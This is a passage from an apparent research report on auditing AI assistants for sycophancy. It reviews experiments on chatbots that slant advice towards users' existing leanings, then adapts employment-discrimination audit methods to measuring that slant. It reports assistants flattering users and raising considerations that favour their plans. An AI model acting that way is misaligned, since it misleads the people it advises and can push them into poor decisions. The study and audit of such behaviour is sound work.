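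The supportive chatbot endorsed users about as often as commercial models did when the researchers ran those models on the same conversations, and the disapproving chatbot endorsed them far less often. The live experiment therefore estimates what would change if companies replaced their assistants with ones that find fault with users. It does not show that today's assistants leave people more convinced that they are right than if they had received no advice.

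Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot because participants often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. Ibrahim and colleagues built one that offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. They used it as the main comparison because affirmation and challenge may each have their own effects, and added a challenging assistant in two of their five studies. They also checked the neutral assistant's text and asked participants how it came across. A neutral assistant has to give the same advice whichever way the user leans, but it does not have to give equal numbers of reasons on each side, since a user with no savings and no clients has more reasons to stay in a job.

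### A chat about hobbies

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports the UK AI Security Institute trial, which had a quite different baseline, a group that talked to GPT-4o about hobbies and interests. The trial randomly assigned 2,302 people from a representative UK sample to this group or one of eight others. Participants in the other eight groups spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships. Those groups differed in whether the model had extra safety instructions, whether it gave specific or general advice, and whether it had the participant's personal details.

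Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Giving the model personal details raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. People followed high-stakes advice about as readily as trivial advice.

The 75.6% may include people who would have acted without the assistant, so it does not measure how many people's behaviour the assistant changed. Someone whom the model told to update her CV, for example, may have been about to do it anyway. The 16-point difference does not solve this, because the two groups were following advice about different things. Trying a new recipe and asking for a promotion differ in difficulty and in how likely people are to do them unprompted. An auditor would need to ask people who had the same problem but had not discussed it whether they had taken the same step. Both figures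 also rely on self-reports.

The hobby group is a better baseline for well-being because both groups answered the same questionnaires. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored slightly lower than people who had talked about hobbies, by 0.09 on a combined scale. By the follow-up, the difference was −0.02 (interval −0.07 to 0.04), so discussing a problem had no detectable lasting effect compared with talking about hobbies. Both conversations could still have helped or harmed people compared with no conversation, but the trial had no group without a conversation to test this.

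People who followed the advice about their problems improved more than people who ignored it, but the hobby group also showed that this difference was not good evidence that the advice worked. The same pattern appeared with advice about hobbies, and was if anything stronger. People who act on suggestions may simply be more motivated to begin with.

Luettgau and colleagues also scored the conversations for sycophancy. The overall score did not predict whether people followed the advice, but flattery did in a later exploratory analysis. Neither result shows cause and effect, because participants helped shape the conversations. The researchers had added a filter that replaced potentially harmful messages before anyone saw them, so the results apply to a somewhat safer assistant than the one on sale.

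### No chat at all

Of the three trials, only Conlon and Schwardmann's compares an assistant's users with people who decided without it. They gave 1,510 US adults ten tasks each, drawn from a set of 30 that other economists had assembled. The tasks included dividing money with a stranger, choosing between savings and shares, estimating a tax bill, and deciding how much tedious work to take on.

After reading a task, participants said which of two ways they were leaning, such as towards sending a stranger "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". For each task, the experimenters then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions. In the control condition, participants went straight to their decision. In the second, they first chatted for about three minutes with an ordinary assistant, which ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 and had instructions meant to imitate a consumer product. In the third,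 the assistant also had instructions to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

To measure the effect, Conlon and Schwardmann estimated this equation for each kind of chat:

Choice = α + β₀ × LeanUp + β₁ × (Chat × LeanUp) + β₂ × (Chat × LeanDown) + ε

LeanUp is 1 for a participant who leaned towards the higher option, such as sending more money, and 0 otherwise. LeanDown is the reverse. Chat is 1 for participants who talked to the assistant, and ε covers everything else that affects a choice. Without a chat, people leaning down choose α on average and people leaning up choose α + β₀, so the gap between them is β₀. With a chat, the averages are α + β₂ and α + β₀ + β₁, and the gap is β₀ + β₁ − β₂. The assistant's effect on divergence is therefore the difference between the two treatment coefficients:

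change in divergence = β₁ − β₂

A positive result means that the assistant pushed the two camps apart. A negative one means that it brought them together.

The ordinary assistant was clearly sycophantic, since on average 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the participant's leaning. Yet people leaning up ended lower than they would have without the chat (β₁ = −0.113), and people leaning down ended higher (β₂ = +0.103), both measured in standard deviations of choices in the control condition. Divergence between the two groups fell by 0.216, from 1.03 standard deviations to 0.81, or by about a fifth.

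In the more sycophantic version, 77% of considerations favoured the participant's leaning. The coefficients for this version were −0.012 and +0.021, a change of −0.033 that is not distinguishable from zero. The standard error of 0.036 implies a 95% interval from about −0.10 to +0.04, so the data rule out all but a very small average widening of the gap.

The results allow three comparisons:

| Comparison | Change in the gap between opposite leanings |
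|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant against no chat | −0.22 standard deviations |
| More sycophantic version against no chat | −0.03 (no detectable change) |
| More sycophantic version against ordinary assistant | +0.18 |

The more sycophantic version looks harmless when compared with no chat, but it leaves people with opposite leanings significantly further apart than the ordinary assistant does. A developer and a critic could each accurately report one of these results and appear to contradict each other. The trial had no neutral assistant, and since the ordinary one was already slanted, the contrast with a neutral one might have been even larger.

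Few people expected the ordinary assistant to bring decisions closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields and asked how a sycophantic assistant would affect the gap. 82.3% predicted that it would widen it. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that asking about sycophancy first may have encouraged that answer.

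The formula would not detect an effect that made everybody more likely to resign by the same amount. The coefficients β₁ and β₂ would be equal, so the change in divergence would be zero, even if thousands of people had left good jobs. An auditor should therefore report both coefficients as well as their difference.

The result also depends on which outcome is measured. Compared with no chat, the more sycophantic version did not widen the gap between the two camps' decisions, but it did widen the gap in their confidence by 0.12 standard deviations, as participants became surer that the right answer lay on their own side. That added confidence might matter later for a decision that people can revisit, such as whether to stay in a job for another year.

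The trial also randomized which model each participant got, so the model versions can be compared. With the ordinary instructions, GPT-5.2 and the older GPT-4o both narrowed the gap, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance. With the sycophantic instructions, GPT-4o still narrowed the gap by 0.09 standard deviations but GPT-5.2 did not, and this difference was statistically significant. A developer that tested GPT-5.2 only with the ordinary instructions would have missed how differently it behaved when told to be supportive.

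### How slanted advice can bring people together

Even when 62% of the considerations an assistant raises favour a user's plan, the other 38% oppose it, and the assistant also states facts the user may not have known. Conlon and Schwardmann think this information explains most of the convergence. In the seven tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary assistant reduced participants' errors by 0.12 standard deviations. The gap also narrowed more in conversations where the assistant stated more facts or raised a larger share of opposing points. These two patterns are only correlations, because participants influenced what the assistant wrote.

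But a slanted selection of facts could still mislead people who took it at face value. Conlon and Schwardmann offer a simple model in which users expect the slant and correct for it. If users know that assistants usually support whatever plan they are given, they learn little from ordinary support and can treat weaker support as a warning. Sycophancy then distorts decisions only when it exceeds what users expect, which would explain why the more sycophantic version cancelled the convergence.

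The data gave some support to this explanation. Among people who used AI at least weekly, the ordinary assistant narrowed the gap by 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 among less frequent users. However, frequent users may differ in other ways, such as being better at asking questions. The data gave little support to other explanations, such as that a chat gives people more time to think or that flattery makes criticism easier to accept.

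A sycophancy score is still useful to an auditor. Across the 30 tasks and both versions, the gap narrowed less where the assistant raised a larger share of supporting considerations, so the score can help rank versions of an assistant and identify topics that need closer study. But it could not predict here whether the assistant would narrow or widen the gap compared with no advice.

### How far the result extends

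These were short paid tasks with small stakes. Bonuses were typically a few dollars or less, and some decisions were hypothetical. A chat lasted about three minutes, and the assistant usually replied in two sentences. No participant was deciding whether to leave a job, and a person who has wanted to resign for a year may weigh opposing arguments very differently from someone who has just read the rules of an investment game.

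Each task also involved only one conversation. An effect too small to detect after three minutes could build up over months, particularly if users start consulting the assistant before anyone else. The three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues found a small shift of this kind in whose advice people preferred.

The outcomes also differ from those in the study by Cheng and colleagues. Deciding how much of $3 to send to a stranger has a moral side, but it does not require anyone to admit having hurt a friend. The evidence for convergence is weaker for the moral tasks, where the ordinary assistant changed the gap by −0.07 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.14 either way. The true effect could therefore be zero or a slight widening. The difference between moral and other tasks was not statistically significant, but that does not establish that convergence occurs in both.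 Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may entrench people's choices more in matters closer to their identity.

Some of the other doubts have good answers. The economists used almost all of an existing set of tasks, so they did not pick tasks to suit their result. The experts who predicted divergence were also predicting it for these same tasks. Removing the instruction to keep replies short doubled their length but left the slant about the same. The assistant was not unusually restrained. When the economists sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, every model raised more supporting than opposing considerations on average, and about three-quarters were less slanted than the assistant in the experiment.

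One study reports harm and the other reports convergence, but these findings are compatible. People could be less willing to apologise after talking to a supportive chatbot than after talking to a disapproving one, yet no less willing than if they had consulted nobody. Repeating the live-chat experiment with a third group that received no advice would test this directly.

### A case where slanted feedback cut success

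When an assistant controls all the new evidence, people can be less likely to find the right answer than if the evidence were random. In a number puzzle that Batista and Griffiths gave participants, people found the hidden rule only about a fifth as often with an ordinary chatbot's examples as with random ones.

Batista and Griffiths also derived what should happen to perfectly rational users. After the first clue, d₀, a user considers each possible rule h with probability p(h | d₀), picks one as a guess and tells the chatbot. The chatbot replies with a new example, d₁, that is typical of the guess. The user treats it as independent evidence and updates. Averaged over all users and all the examples they might see, the result is:

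E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

The average belief in each rule stays the same because the chatbot draws its examples from the users' own guesses. Across all users, the examples match what they already expected, so the average does not move. But each user keeps seeing examples that fit one guess and grows more certain of it.

In the experiment, people rated their confidence from 0 to 100 in each of three rounds. Their confidence rose by 9.5 points when the chatbot chose examples to fit their guesses and by 5.4 points with the ordinary chatbot. It fell by 57 points with random examples, because these often contradicted the guesses. More people left before the final rating in the random group (16.1%) than in the group shown examples that fit their guesses (1.8%). Those departures could not explain the fall, which would still have averaged about 48 points if everyone who left had kept their original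 confidence.

Random examples are a demanding baseline because they are an unbiased sample of the truth, and no group tried to find the rule without further examples. The derivation implies that such a group would have done about as well as the users of a sycophantic chatbot, since their average beliefs would be the same. On this account, slanted feedback keeps people from making discoveries they would have made with fair evidence, but doesn't make them less accurate than they were before they asked. Similarly, the more sycophantic assistant in the trial by Conlon and Schwardmann left decisions about as far apart as without a chat, but made people on each side more confident.

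The puzzle may exaggerate the problem, because an example that fits a wrong guess gives the user no reason to doubt the guess, whereas even a flattering reply about a job usually mentions some drawbacks. The task also took only about five minutes.

### Whether users prefer more sycophancy

If users prefer flattery, competition could push companies to supply more of it. Cheng and colleagues found such a preference in their live chats, after which people rated the supportive chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality than the disapproving one's and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to reduce sycophancy.

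Conlon and Schwardmann found instead that participants slightly preferred the ordinary chatbot to a more sycophantic version. They rated the sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for it again, although this difference was only marginally significant. The request had real consequences for a few randomly chosen participants, which makes it better evidence than a stated intention.

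These findings can both be true because the studies compared different things. One compared roughly the level of support in commercial products with open disapproval, and the other compared that level with stronger support. People may like about as much support as they now get, and dislike both less and more. If so, companies would have little reason to change the level. Conlon and Schwardmann also found no significant trend in the sycophancy of new models since 2024.

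The GPT-4o update fits this explanation poorly, since the users who tried that more sycophantic version seemed to like it. But the update also changed other things, and those users were asking their own questions rather than working through an economist's tasks. Users may want more support in some kinds of conversation than in others, but neither study measured preferences across enough kinds to tell.

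### Baselines for the job-leaving audit

To judge whether an assistant makes people's career decisions better or worse, an audit should mainly compare its users with similar people who do not use it but are free to ask anyone else. The best second baseline is a neutral version of the same assistant, because that comparison would show whether sycophancy causes an effect and whether the developer could remove that effect. One way to build the neutral version is to keep the user's leaning out of the model's input, although users who write freely will often reveal which option they favor.

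Each added baseline requires many more participants, because the auditor has to compare two camps with different leanings within every group. Suppose the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point change in the gap between the camps. If about half of each camp resigns, which is the least favourable case, the auditor needs about 780 people from each camp in each group. That is roughly 3,100 people for one baseline and 4,700 for two.

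The auditor should also announce the main baseline before seeing any results. Otherwise a developer could choose "no advice" after learning that it makes the assistant look harmless, and a critic could choose the neutral assistant for the opposite reason.

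## Comparing outcome rates between groups of users

After choosing a baseline and recording what people decided, the auditor compares rates between groups. An auditor of an assistant can use the standard method from employment audits, but has to change what counts as a normal result.

### The four-fifths rule

The EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023), a guide for employers that use hiring software, gives an example in which 80 white and 40 Black applicants take a personality test that an algorithm scores. 48 white and 12 Black applicants advance to the next round. A group's selection rate is the number selected divided by the number of candidates, which is 60% for white applicants and 30% for Black applicants. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. For Black applicants, it is 30 ÷ 60, or 0.5.

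The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies generally regard an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, and generally don't regard a higher ratio that way (EEOC, 2024). The personality test's ratio is well below that threshold. This gives the employer a reason to examine the test more closely, but it doesn't make the test illegal, since the employer may be able to justify it.

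Under the Guidelines, a ratio above 0.8 can still count as adverse impact if the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer's actions discouraged one group from applying. A ratio below 0.8 might not count if it is based on small numbers, or if a special recruiting drive brought in an unusual pool of candidates. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at a longer period or at results from the same procedure elsewhere.

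### Two or three standard deviations

The impact ratio takes no account of chance. The U.S. Supreme Court described the usual test for chance in *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about grand juries in Hidalgo County, Texas. Mexican Americans made up 79.1% of the county's population. Over 11 years the county summoned 870 people for grand jury service, so a random draw would have produced about 688 Mexican Americans. The actual number was 339. No random draw would hit 688 exactly every time, and the standard deviation measures how far it would typically stray:

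√(870 × 0.791 × 0.209) ≈ 12

The shortfall of 349 people is about 29 standard deviations. The Court wrote that in large samples, a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the draw was random. Chance alone produces a difference of two or more standard deviations about 5% of the time, and three or more about 0.3% of the time.

Ruling out chance does not identify the cause. Justice Powell argued in dissent that even if chance had not produced the shortfall, one could still doubt that anyone had discriminated on purpose, because three of the five commissioners who picked the names were Mexican American. The majority answered that people can discriminate against their own group and that the state had offered almost no evidence for another explanation.

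In *Castaneda* the population share was a fixed number. When an auditor compares two groups of applicants, chance affects both rates, and the relevant measure is the standard error of the gap, meaning the typical size of the gap that chance would create between two groups with equal prospects. In the personality-test example, 60 of the 120 applicants went through, so the overall rate is 0.5:

standard error = √(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/80 + 1/40)) ≈ 0.097

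The gap of 0.30 is about 3.1 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The result also depends heavily on which group is used for comparison. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), a suburban district near St. Louis had hired 405 teachers in two years, 15 of them Black. The government compared this with the city and county of St. Louis together, where 15.4% of teachers were Black. At that rate, the district would have been expected to hire about 62 Black teachers, and it fell short by more than six standard deviations. The district wanted to leave out the city, which had been trying to keep its own teaching staff half Black. Without the city, 5.7% of teachers were Black, so the expected number fell to 23 and the shortfall to less than two standard deviations.

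The Court sent the case back so that the trial court could decide which labour market was the right one. Justice Stevens, dissenting, thought the answer was already clear, because a third of the teachers the district hired had been living in the city. Nobody disputed the arithmetic. An auditor who picks the wrong baseline for an assistant can likewise reach a wrong conclusion even when the calculation is correct.

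### When the ratio and the significance test disagree

The ratio measures the size of a difference and the standard error measures how easily chance could produce it, so the two can lead to opposite conclusions.

| Selected | Impact ratio | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 48 of 80 against 12 of 40 | 0.50 | 3.1 |
| 10 of 20 against 7 of 20 | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| 5,000 of 10,000 against 4,500 of 10,000 | 0.90 | 7.1 |

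The employer in the second row fails the four-fifths rule, but three more selections would have made the groups equal, and gaps of that size often occur by chance. The employer in the third row passes the rule, but its gap would almost never occur by chance.

The second kind of conflict arose in a case that reached a federal appeals court in Boston. The city's police department tested officers' hair for drugs every year. From 1999 to 2006, 55 of 4,222 tests on Black officers and cadets came back positive for cocaine, compared with 30 of 10,885 on white ones. The officers who sued said that the test gave false positives for hair types common among Black people, but the department denied this. The pass rates were 98.7% and 99.7%, an impact ratio of 0.99, yet Black officers tested positive almost five times as often. The department itself calculated the difference as 7.14 standard deviations.

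In *Jones v. City of Boston*, the police department argued that a difference that passed the four-fifths rule was too small to matter. Kayatta (2014), writing for the court, rejected this argument, using the example of a police force with 500 Black and 1,200 white officers that fires 90 Black officers and no white ones. If "selected" means keeping the job, the selection rates are 82% and 100%, and the force passes. If it means losing the job, the force fails, but it would also fail after firing a single Black officer and no white ones. The rule doesn't specify which meaning to use.

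The department reasonably objected that with enough data, even trivial differences become statistically significant. For example, a coin that lands on tails 50.1% of the time in a million flips differs significantly from a fair one. Some other courts have dismissed claims because the difference, though statistically significant, was small. Kayatta replied that statisticians have no accepted threshold for how large a difference must be to matter, and that it depends on the stakes. A slight increase in a drug's mild side effects may be acceptable when the same increase in deaths is not. The court let the officers' claim go forward and left open whether the department could justify the test.

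The developer of a popular assistant may be able to compare groups of a million users each, and at that size a difference of 0.2 percentage points in the share who resign would be statistically significant. An outside researcher with 40 volunteers could miss a much larger difference. Both should report the size of the effect and its standard error, because whether a result is statistically significant depends mostly on how many people they studied.

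### Grouping users by initial leaning

Race and sex are the obvious groups to compare in an employment case because the law protects them. Sycophancy has no protected groups, but a sycophantic assistant by definition favours different conclusions for people with different leanings. An auditor looking for sycophancy should therefore group users by their initial leaning.

As an invented example, suppose an auditor studies 4,000 people in the job-leaving case. Half are inclined to leave and half to stay. Within each group, the auditor picks 1,000 people by lottery to get the assistant, and the other 1,000 go without it.

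| | Inclined to leave: share who left | Inclined to stay: share who left | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the assistant | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| With the assistant | 70% | 15% | 55 points |

The ratio is far below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8 both among the assistant's users (15 ÷ 70, or 0.21) and among people who never used it (20 ÷ 60, or 0.33). The rule assumes that the groups would have similar rates if nothing were wrong. That is a fair starting point for race, which should not affect whether someone gets a job, but people's leanings ought to affect what they do. In 29 of the 30 tasks in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, leanings significantly predicted the decisions of people who got no advice.

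The informative figure is the change in the gap:

(70 − 15) − (60 − 20) = 55 − 40 = 15 points

All four rates are subject to chance, so the standard error combines them:

√[(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 1,000] ≈ 0.027

The gap widened by about 5.5 standard errors, enough for an auditor to dismiss chance under the *Castaneda* standard. The lottery makes other differences between the groups an unlikely explanation. With the assistant, 100 more people left in one camp and 50 fewer left in the other, so it changed at least 150 decisions among its 2,000 users. The true number could be higher, because within each camp, people the assistant talked into leaving offset people it talked out of leaving.

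An auditor could instead compare the two impact ratios, 0.33 and 0.21, but the result would depend on which outcome the auditor counts, as it did with the imaginary police force. The ratio with the assistant is 64% of the ratio without it if the auditor counts people who left, and 71% if the auditor counts people who stayed. The gap in percentage points widens from 40 to 55 either way, so it is the better measure here.

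An audit of real career decisions could also add a third group of people who are truly undecided. A purely sycophantic assistant would have no leaning to follow with them, so if they also start resigning more often, the assistant probably has a general bias towards resigning.

### Harms that fall evenly on everyone

A hiring test that wrongly rejects half the good candidates in every group can still pass the four-fifths rule, with an impact ratio of 1.0. Employment auditors can mostly ignore such errors because discrimination law is about differences between groups, but an auditor of an AI assistant has to take them into account, because bad advice harms users even when it affects every group equally.

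An effect that is the same in both camps does not change the gap between them. If resignations rise by 10 points in each camp, the gap is still 40 points, even though 200 of the assistant's 2,000 users have left jobs they would otherwise have kept. The auditor therefore also needs the average shift, which is the mean of the changes in the two camps. Here it is 10 points, or about seven standard errors.

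The two measures separate several kinds of influence, again with invented figures and the same starting rates of 60% and 20%:

| What the assistant does | Inclined to leave | Inclined to stay | Change in gap | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes each camp its own way | 70% | 15% | +15 | +2.5 |
| Pushes everyone towards leaving | 70% | 30% | 0 | +10 |
| Pulls the camps together | 55% | 25% | −10 | 0 |
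| Makes a random tenth of people reverse their decision | 58% | 26% | −8 | +2 |

In a hiring case, an investigator can compare groups with each other using only the employer's own files. To measure the average shift in users' decisions, an auditor of an AI assistant needs an outside comparison, because no comparison among the assistant's users will reveal an effect that is the same for all of them.

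The average also depends on the share of users in each camp. The first assistant in the table raises resignations by 2.5 points when the camps are equal in size. If only a fifth of its real users are inclined to leave, the average becomes 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−5), or −2 points, so the assistant reduces resignations overall. The auditor should weight the camps by their true sizes before claiming that an assistant makes people quit.

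A narrower gap, as in the last row of the table, isn't necessarily good news. An assistant that only confuses people can also narrow the gap in a yes-or-no decision. Random errors switch people to the other choice, and because most people in each group start with the choice their group favors, more switch away from it than toward it. Conlon and Schwardmann found some evidence of this in their three yes-or-no tasks. When they replaced the choices in those tasks with participants' certainty about which option was better, the convergence they measured across all 30 tasks fell from 0.21 to 0.13 standard deviations. Confusion is a poor explanation for the remaining convergence, since the assistant also made answers more accurate in tasks that had a correct answer. But resigning is also a yes-or-no decision, so an auditor who finds that an assistant brings the groups closer together should check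 whether the people who changed their decisions had good reasons to.

### Grouping by age, experience or vulnerability

Both measures can be zero even when the assistant does harm. Among people inclined to leave, it might talk 100 well-prepared founders out of a good plan to leave and 100 people with no savings into a bad one. The share who leave would stay at 60%, so the auditor would have to split this group by savings to see the harm.

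An auditor may have three good reasons to add a grouping of this kind. The first is that the auditor expects the advice to work differently on some people. In the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, for example, the assistant narrowed the gap less among people who seldom used AI tools. The second is that the same mistake harms some people more, as a failed business does for someone with three weeks of savings or three children. The third is that the auditor suspects ordinary discrimination, for instance that the assistant urges more caution on women than on men in the same circumstances.

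In that last case the impact ratio becomes useful again. If 40% of both women and men leave when they don't have the assistant, and 35% of women and 45% of men leave when they do, the ratio falls from 1.0 to 0.78. Some effects may appear only for people with a particular combination of traits. The EEOC gives the example of a hiring tool that disadvantages Asian women. An employer could overlook this if it checked race and sex only separately.

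As with leanings, equal rates are not the natural standard for most traits. People close to retirement may start fewer businesses whatever advice they get. The auditor should therefore compare the assistant's effect on older users with its effect on younger ones, not how many in each group resign.

### The price of many groups

Each split leaves fewer people in each group. In the job-leaving example, the standard error of the change in the gap is 2.7 points for all 4,000 people. If the auditor splits them equally into younger and older users and tests whether the gap widened more in one group, the standard error of that difference is about 5.4 points. Measuring a difference between two groups as precisely as the overall effect therefore requires four times as many people.

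Splitting users into finer groups makes real differences harder to detect. Four age bands, two sexes and three levels of experience make 24 groups, with about 42 people in each cell of the table. The standard error within a group is then about 13 points, so a real 15-point widening of a gap would usually go undetected. The Boston drug tests show how small numbers can mislead. In 2003 the racial difference was just significant, at 2.01 standard deviations. In 2005 Black officers were about seven times as likely as white officers to test positive, up from about five times in 2003. But the difference was not significant, at 1.43 standard deviations, because there were fewer positive tests, only four in all, so the result doesn't show that the test was fair that year.

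Combining the years solved this problem, but the department objected that many of the same officers appeared in the data year after year, so the results were not independent. Kayatta found that the department had raised this objection too late and too vaguely. The concern is valid for auditors of assistants, who may have hundreds of conversations from one user. A thousand conversations with 50 people provide much less information than one conversation each with 1,000 people, and the standard error has to reflect that.

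Testing many groups also produces false alarms. At the 5% level, an assistant with no effect on anyone has about a 71% chance of showing a "significant" effect in at least one of 24 independent groups. Conlon and Schwardmann, for example, tested 30 tasks one at a time and found that the ordinary assistant pushed people apart in only one, which asked how much they would pay for two bags of coffee (p = 0.054). At the looser 10% level they used for this count, chance alone would produce one or two such results in each direction, so the coffee result needs no special explanation. The camps moved closer together in ten tasks, far more than chance would produce.

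The Bonferroni correction is a simple way to guard against chance findings. It divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 24 groups, a result then has to reach about 3.1 standard errors instead of two, which makes real effects in small groups even harder to find. It is usually better to choose two or three groups before looking at the data, each for a definite reason to worry about it. The auditor can still search the remaining groups for surprises, as long as any apparent effect is tested again on new users before it is reported as real.

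## Matched requests and the success rates of endorsed plans

Comparing outcome rates can show that two groups fared differently, but not why. Employers know things about their applicants that researchers don't, and any of these might explain the gap. Employment researchers have two other methods. One is to invent applicants, so that the researcher controls everything the employer sees. The other is to ignore what the employer saw and check how the people it hired performed.

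### Invented job applicants

In a matched-pair test, an auditor sends two requests that differ in only one feature and compares how they are treated. The best-known example is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 fictitious résumés adapted from those of real job seekers. They randomly gave each résumé a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh, or a distinctively Black one, such as Lakisha Washington. Most employers received four résumés, one stronger and one weaker under each kind of name. Because the names were assigned at random, applicants with white and Black names were equally qualified on average.

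Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names, an impact ratio of 0.67. A white name raised the chance of a callback as much as eight extra years of experience did. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

Bertrand and Mullainathan could not translate these figures into jobs or wages lost, because their applicants never attended an interview. They also could not identify which employers discriminated. White applicants did better at 111 of the advertisements and Black applicants at 46, but each advertisement received at most four résumés, so luck could explain any single result.

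### Finding the firms responsible

In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) ran a much larger experiment to find out which firms discriminated. They sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies. At each company they applied for up to 125 entry-level jobs, each in a different county, and sent four pairs of applications per job. Each pair had one application with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively white name.

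Companies contacted 24% of the applicants, and a Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. That is an impact ratio of about 0.92, which would pass the four-fifths rule. But the gap varied widely between companies. Kline and colleagues used the number of applications to estimate how much of the variation in the measured gaps was due to chance. After they removed it, the companies' true gaps still had a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Most companies discriminated mildly and a few did so heavily. The worst fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

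Kline and colleagues tested 108 companies and limited the false discovery rate, the expected share of mistakes among the companies they flagged, to 5%. They chose this over the Bonferroni correction, which would have missed many real cases with so many tests. They flagged 23 companies, about one of which should be a mistake. These companies accounted for nearly 40% of the lost contacts.

The results for sex show why an auditor should look beyond the average. Men and women were equally likely to hear back overall, but the gap between them varied more across companies than the racial gap did, because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. An assistant could likewise encourage risk in questions about careers and caution in questions about investments, and show no slant on average. The auditor can send enough requests to judge each subject, or each product built on the same model,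 separately, as Kline and colleagues did for each company.

### Why identical résumés may not settle the matter

In 1993 the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman argued that audits can mislead even when the résumés are identical and employers think equally well of both groups on average. Heckman (1998) later wrote in *Detecting Discrimination* that audits can find discrimination where there is none and hide it where it exists.

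The problem lies in what a résumé leaves out. An employer calls back applicants whose expected productivity clears some bar, and part of that productivity doesn't appear on paper. Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, writes the chance of a callback as:

White applicant: Φ[(βX − c) / σ_W]

Black applicant: Φ[(βX + γ − c) / σ_B]

X stands for the qualifications on the résumé, β for how much they matter and c for the bar. The two σ terms measure how widely the unseen part of productivity varies in each group, and Φ turns the result into a probability using a bell curve. γ represents discrimination and is negative if employers mark Black applicants down.

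Suppose γ is zero, so nobody discriminates, but the unseen part varies one and a half times as much among white applicants as among Black applicants (σ_W = 1.5, σ_B = 1). If the résumés fall one unit short of the bar, only applicants with unusually good unseen qualities clear it. A larger share of white applicants have such qualities, so employers call back 25% of white applicants and 16% of Black applicants. If the résumés are one unit above the bar, only unusually bad unseen qualities rule anyone out. These are also more common among white applicants, so employers call back 75% of white applicants and 84% of Black applicants. Fair employers therefore seem to discriminate against Black applicants when the résumés are weak and against white applicants when they are strong.

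Neumark's correction requires résumés of varying quality. A better résumé raises callbacks less for a group whose unseen qualities vary more. A researcher can therefore compare the effect of better résumés on each group's callbacks to estimate the ratio of the two groups' spreads in unseen qualities, and then solve for γ.

Neumark could apply his correction to Bertrand and Mullainathan's data because they used both stronger and weaker résumés. Better qualifications helped Black applicants less, which implies that they varied more in qualities the résumés didn't show. If the résumés were below employers' standard for a callback, as Neumark's estimates suggest, this wider spread would have raised Black callbacks and hidden some of the discrimination. After removing its effect, he estimated that employers' lower valuation of Black applicants reduced their callback rate by 5.4 to 8.6 percentage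 points, compared with 3 points before the correction. But these estimates have a margin of error of nearly eight points, and the difference in spread could be due to chance.

The correction also assumes that employers value a given qualification equally whoever holds it. If they give Black applicants less credit for the same honours or experience, the weaker response to better résumés is itself discrimination and is not evidence about spread. Neumark can partly test this by checking whether the response is weaker by the same proportion for every qualification, and the data do not reject the assumption.

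In *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, Neumark and Rich (2019) applied the correction to ten experiments that had all found discrimination. The four housing studies still showed discrimination after the correction. In the six labour-market studies, just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. A loss of significance is weak evidence that employers were fair, because the correction makes estimates much less precise. In the reanalysis of Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, it made the standard error about six times as large.

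### Sending an assistant the same facts twice

In a matched-pair test, the auditor sends the assistant two versions of the same account of a situation. In the job-leaving case, both versions would describe the same circumstances, but one would add that the user is inclined to leave and the other that the user is inclined to stay. Other pairs could differ only in the user's sex, or in whether the message sounds calm or anxious. Raters then judge which choice each reply favours, without knowing which version produced it.

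An auditor can send an assistant the same request a hundred times in separate conversations, whereas an employer would notice a hundred copies of the same résumé. Auditors need this repetition because replies vary by chance. It is also practical across many products. Conlon and Schwardmann, for example, sent 60 opening messages to 102 models.

An objection similar to Heckman and Siegelman's applies here. A stated leaning is some evidence about facts the writer left out, and whether it changes the reply depends on how close the decision already was. An assistant might advise both writers to stay if they have three weeks of savings, and encourage both to go if they have three years of savings and ten clients. A test that used only one of these cases would find no slant, even if the assistant followed the user's leaning whenever the facts were less clear.

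The auditor should vary the strength of the facts, much as Neumark recommends varying the quality of résumés. The auditor can then compare the effect of stating a leaning with the effect of changing the facts. If stating a leaning changes the reply as much as six extra months of savings would, readers can judge whether a leaning deserves that much weight.

### Political personas

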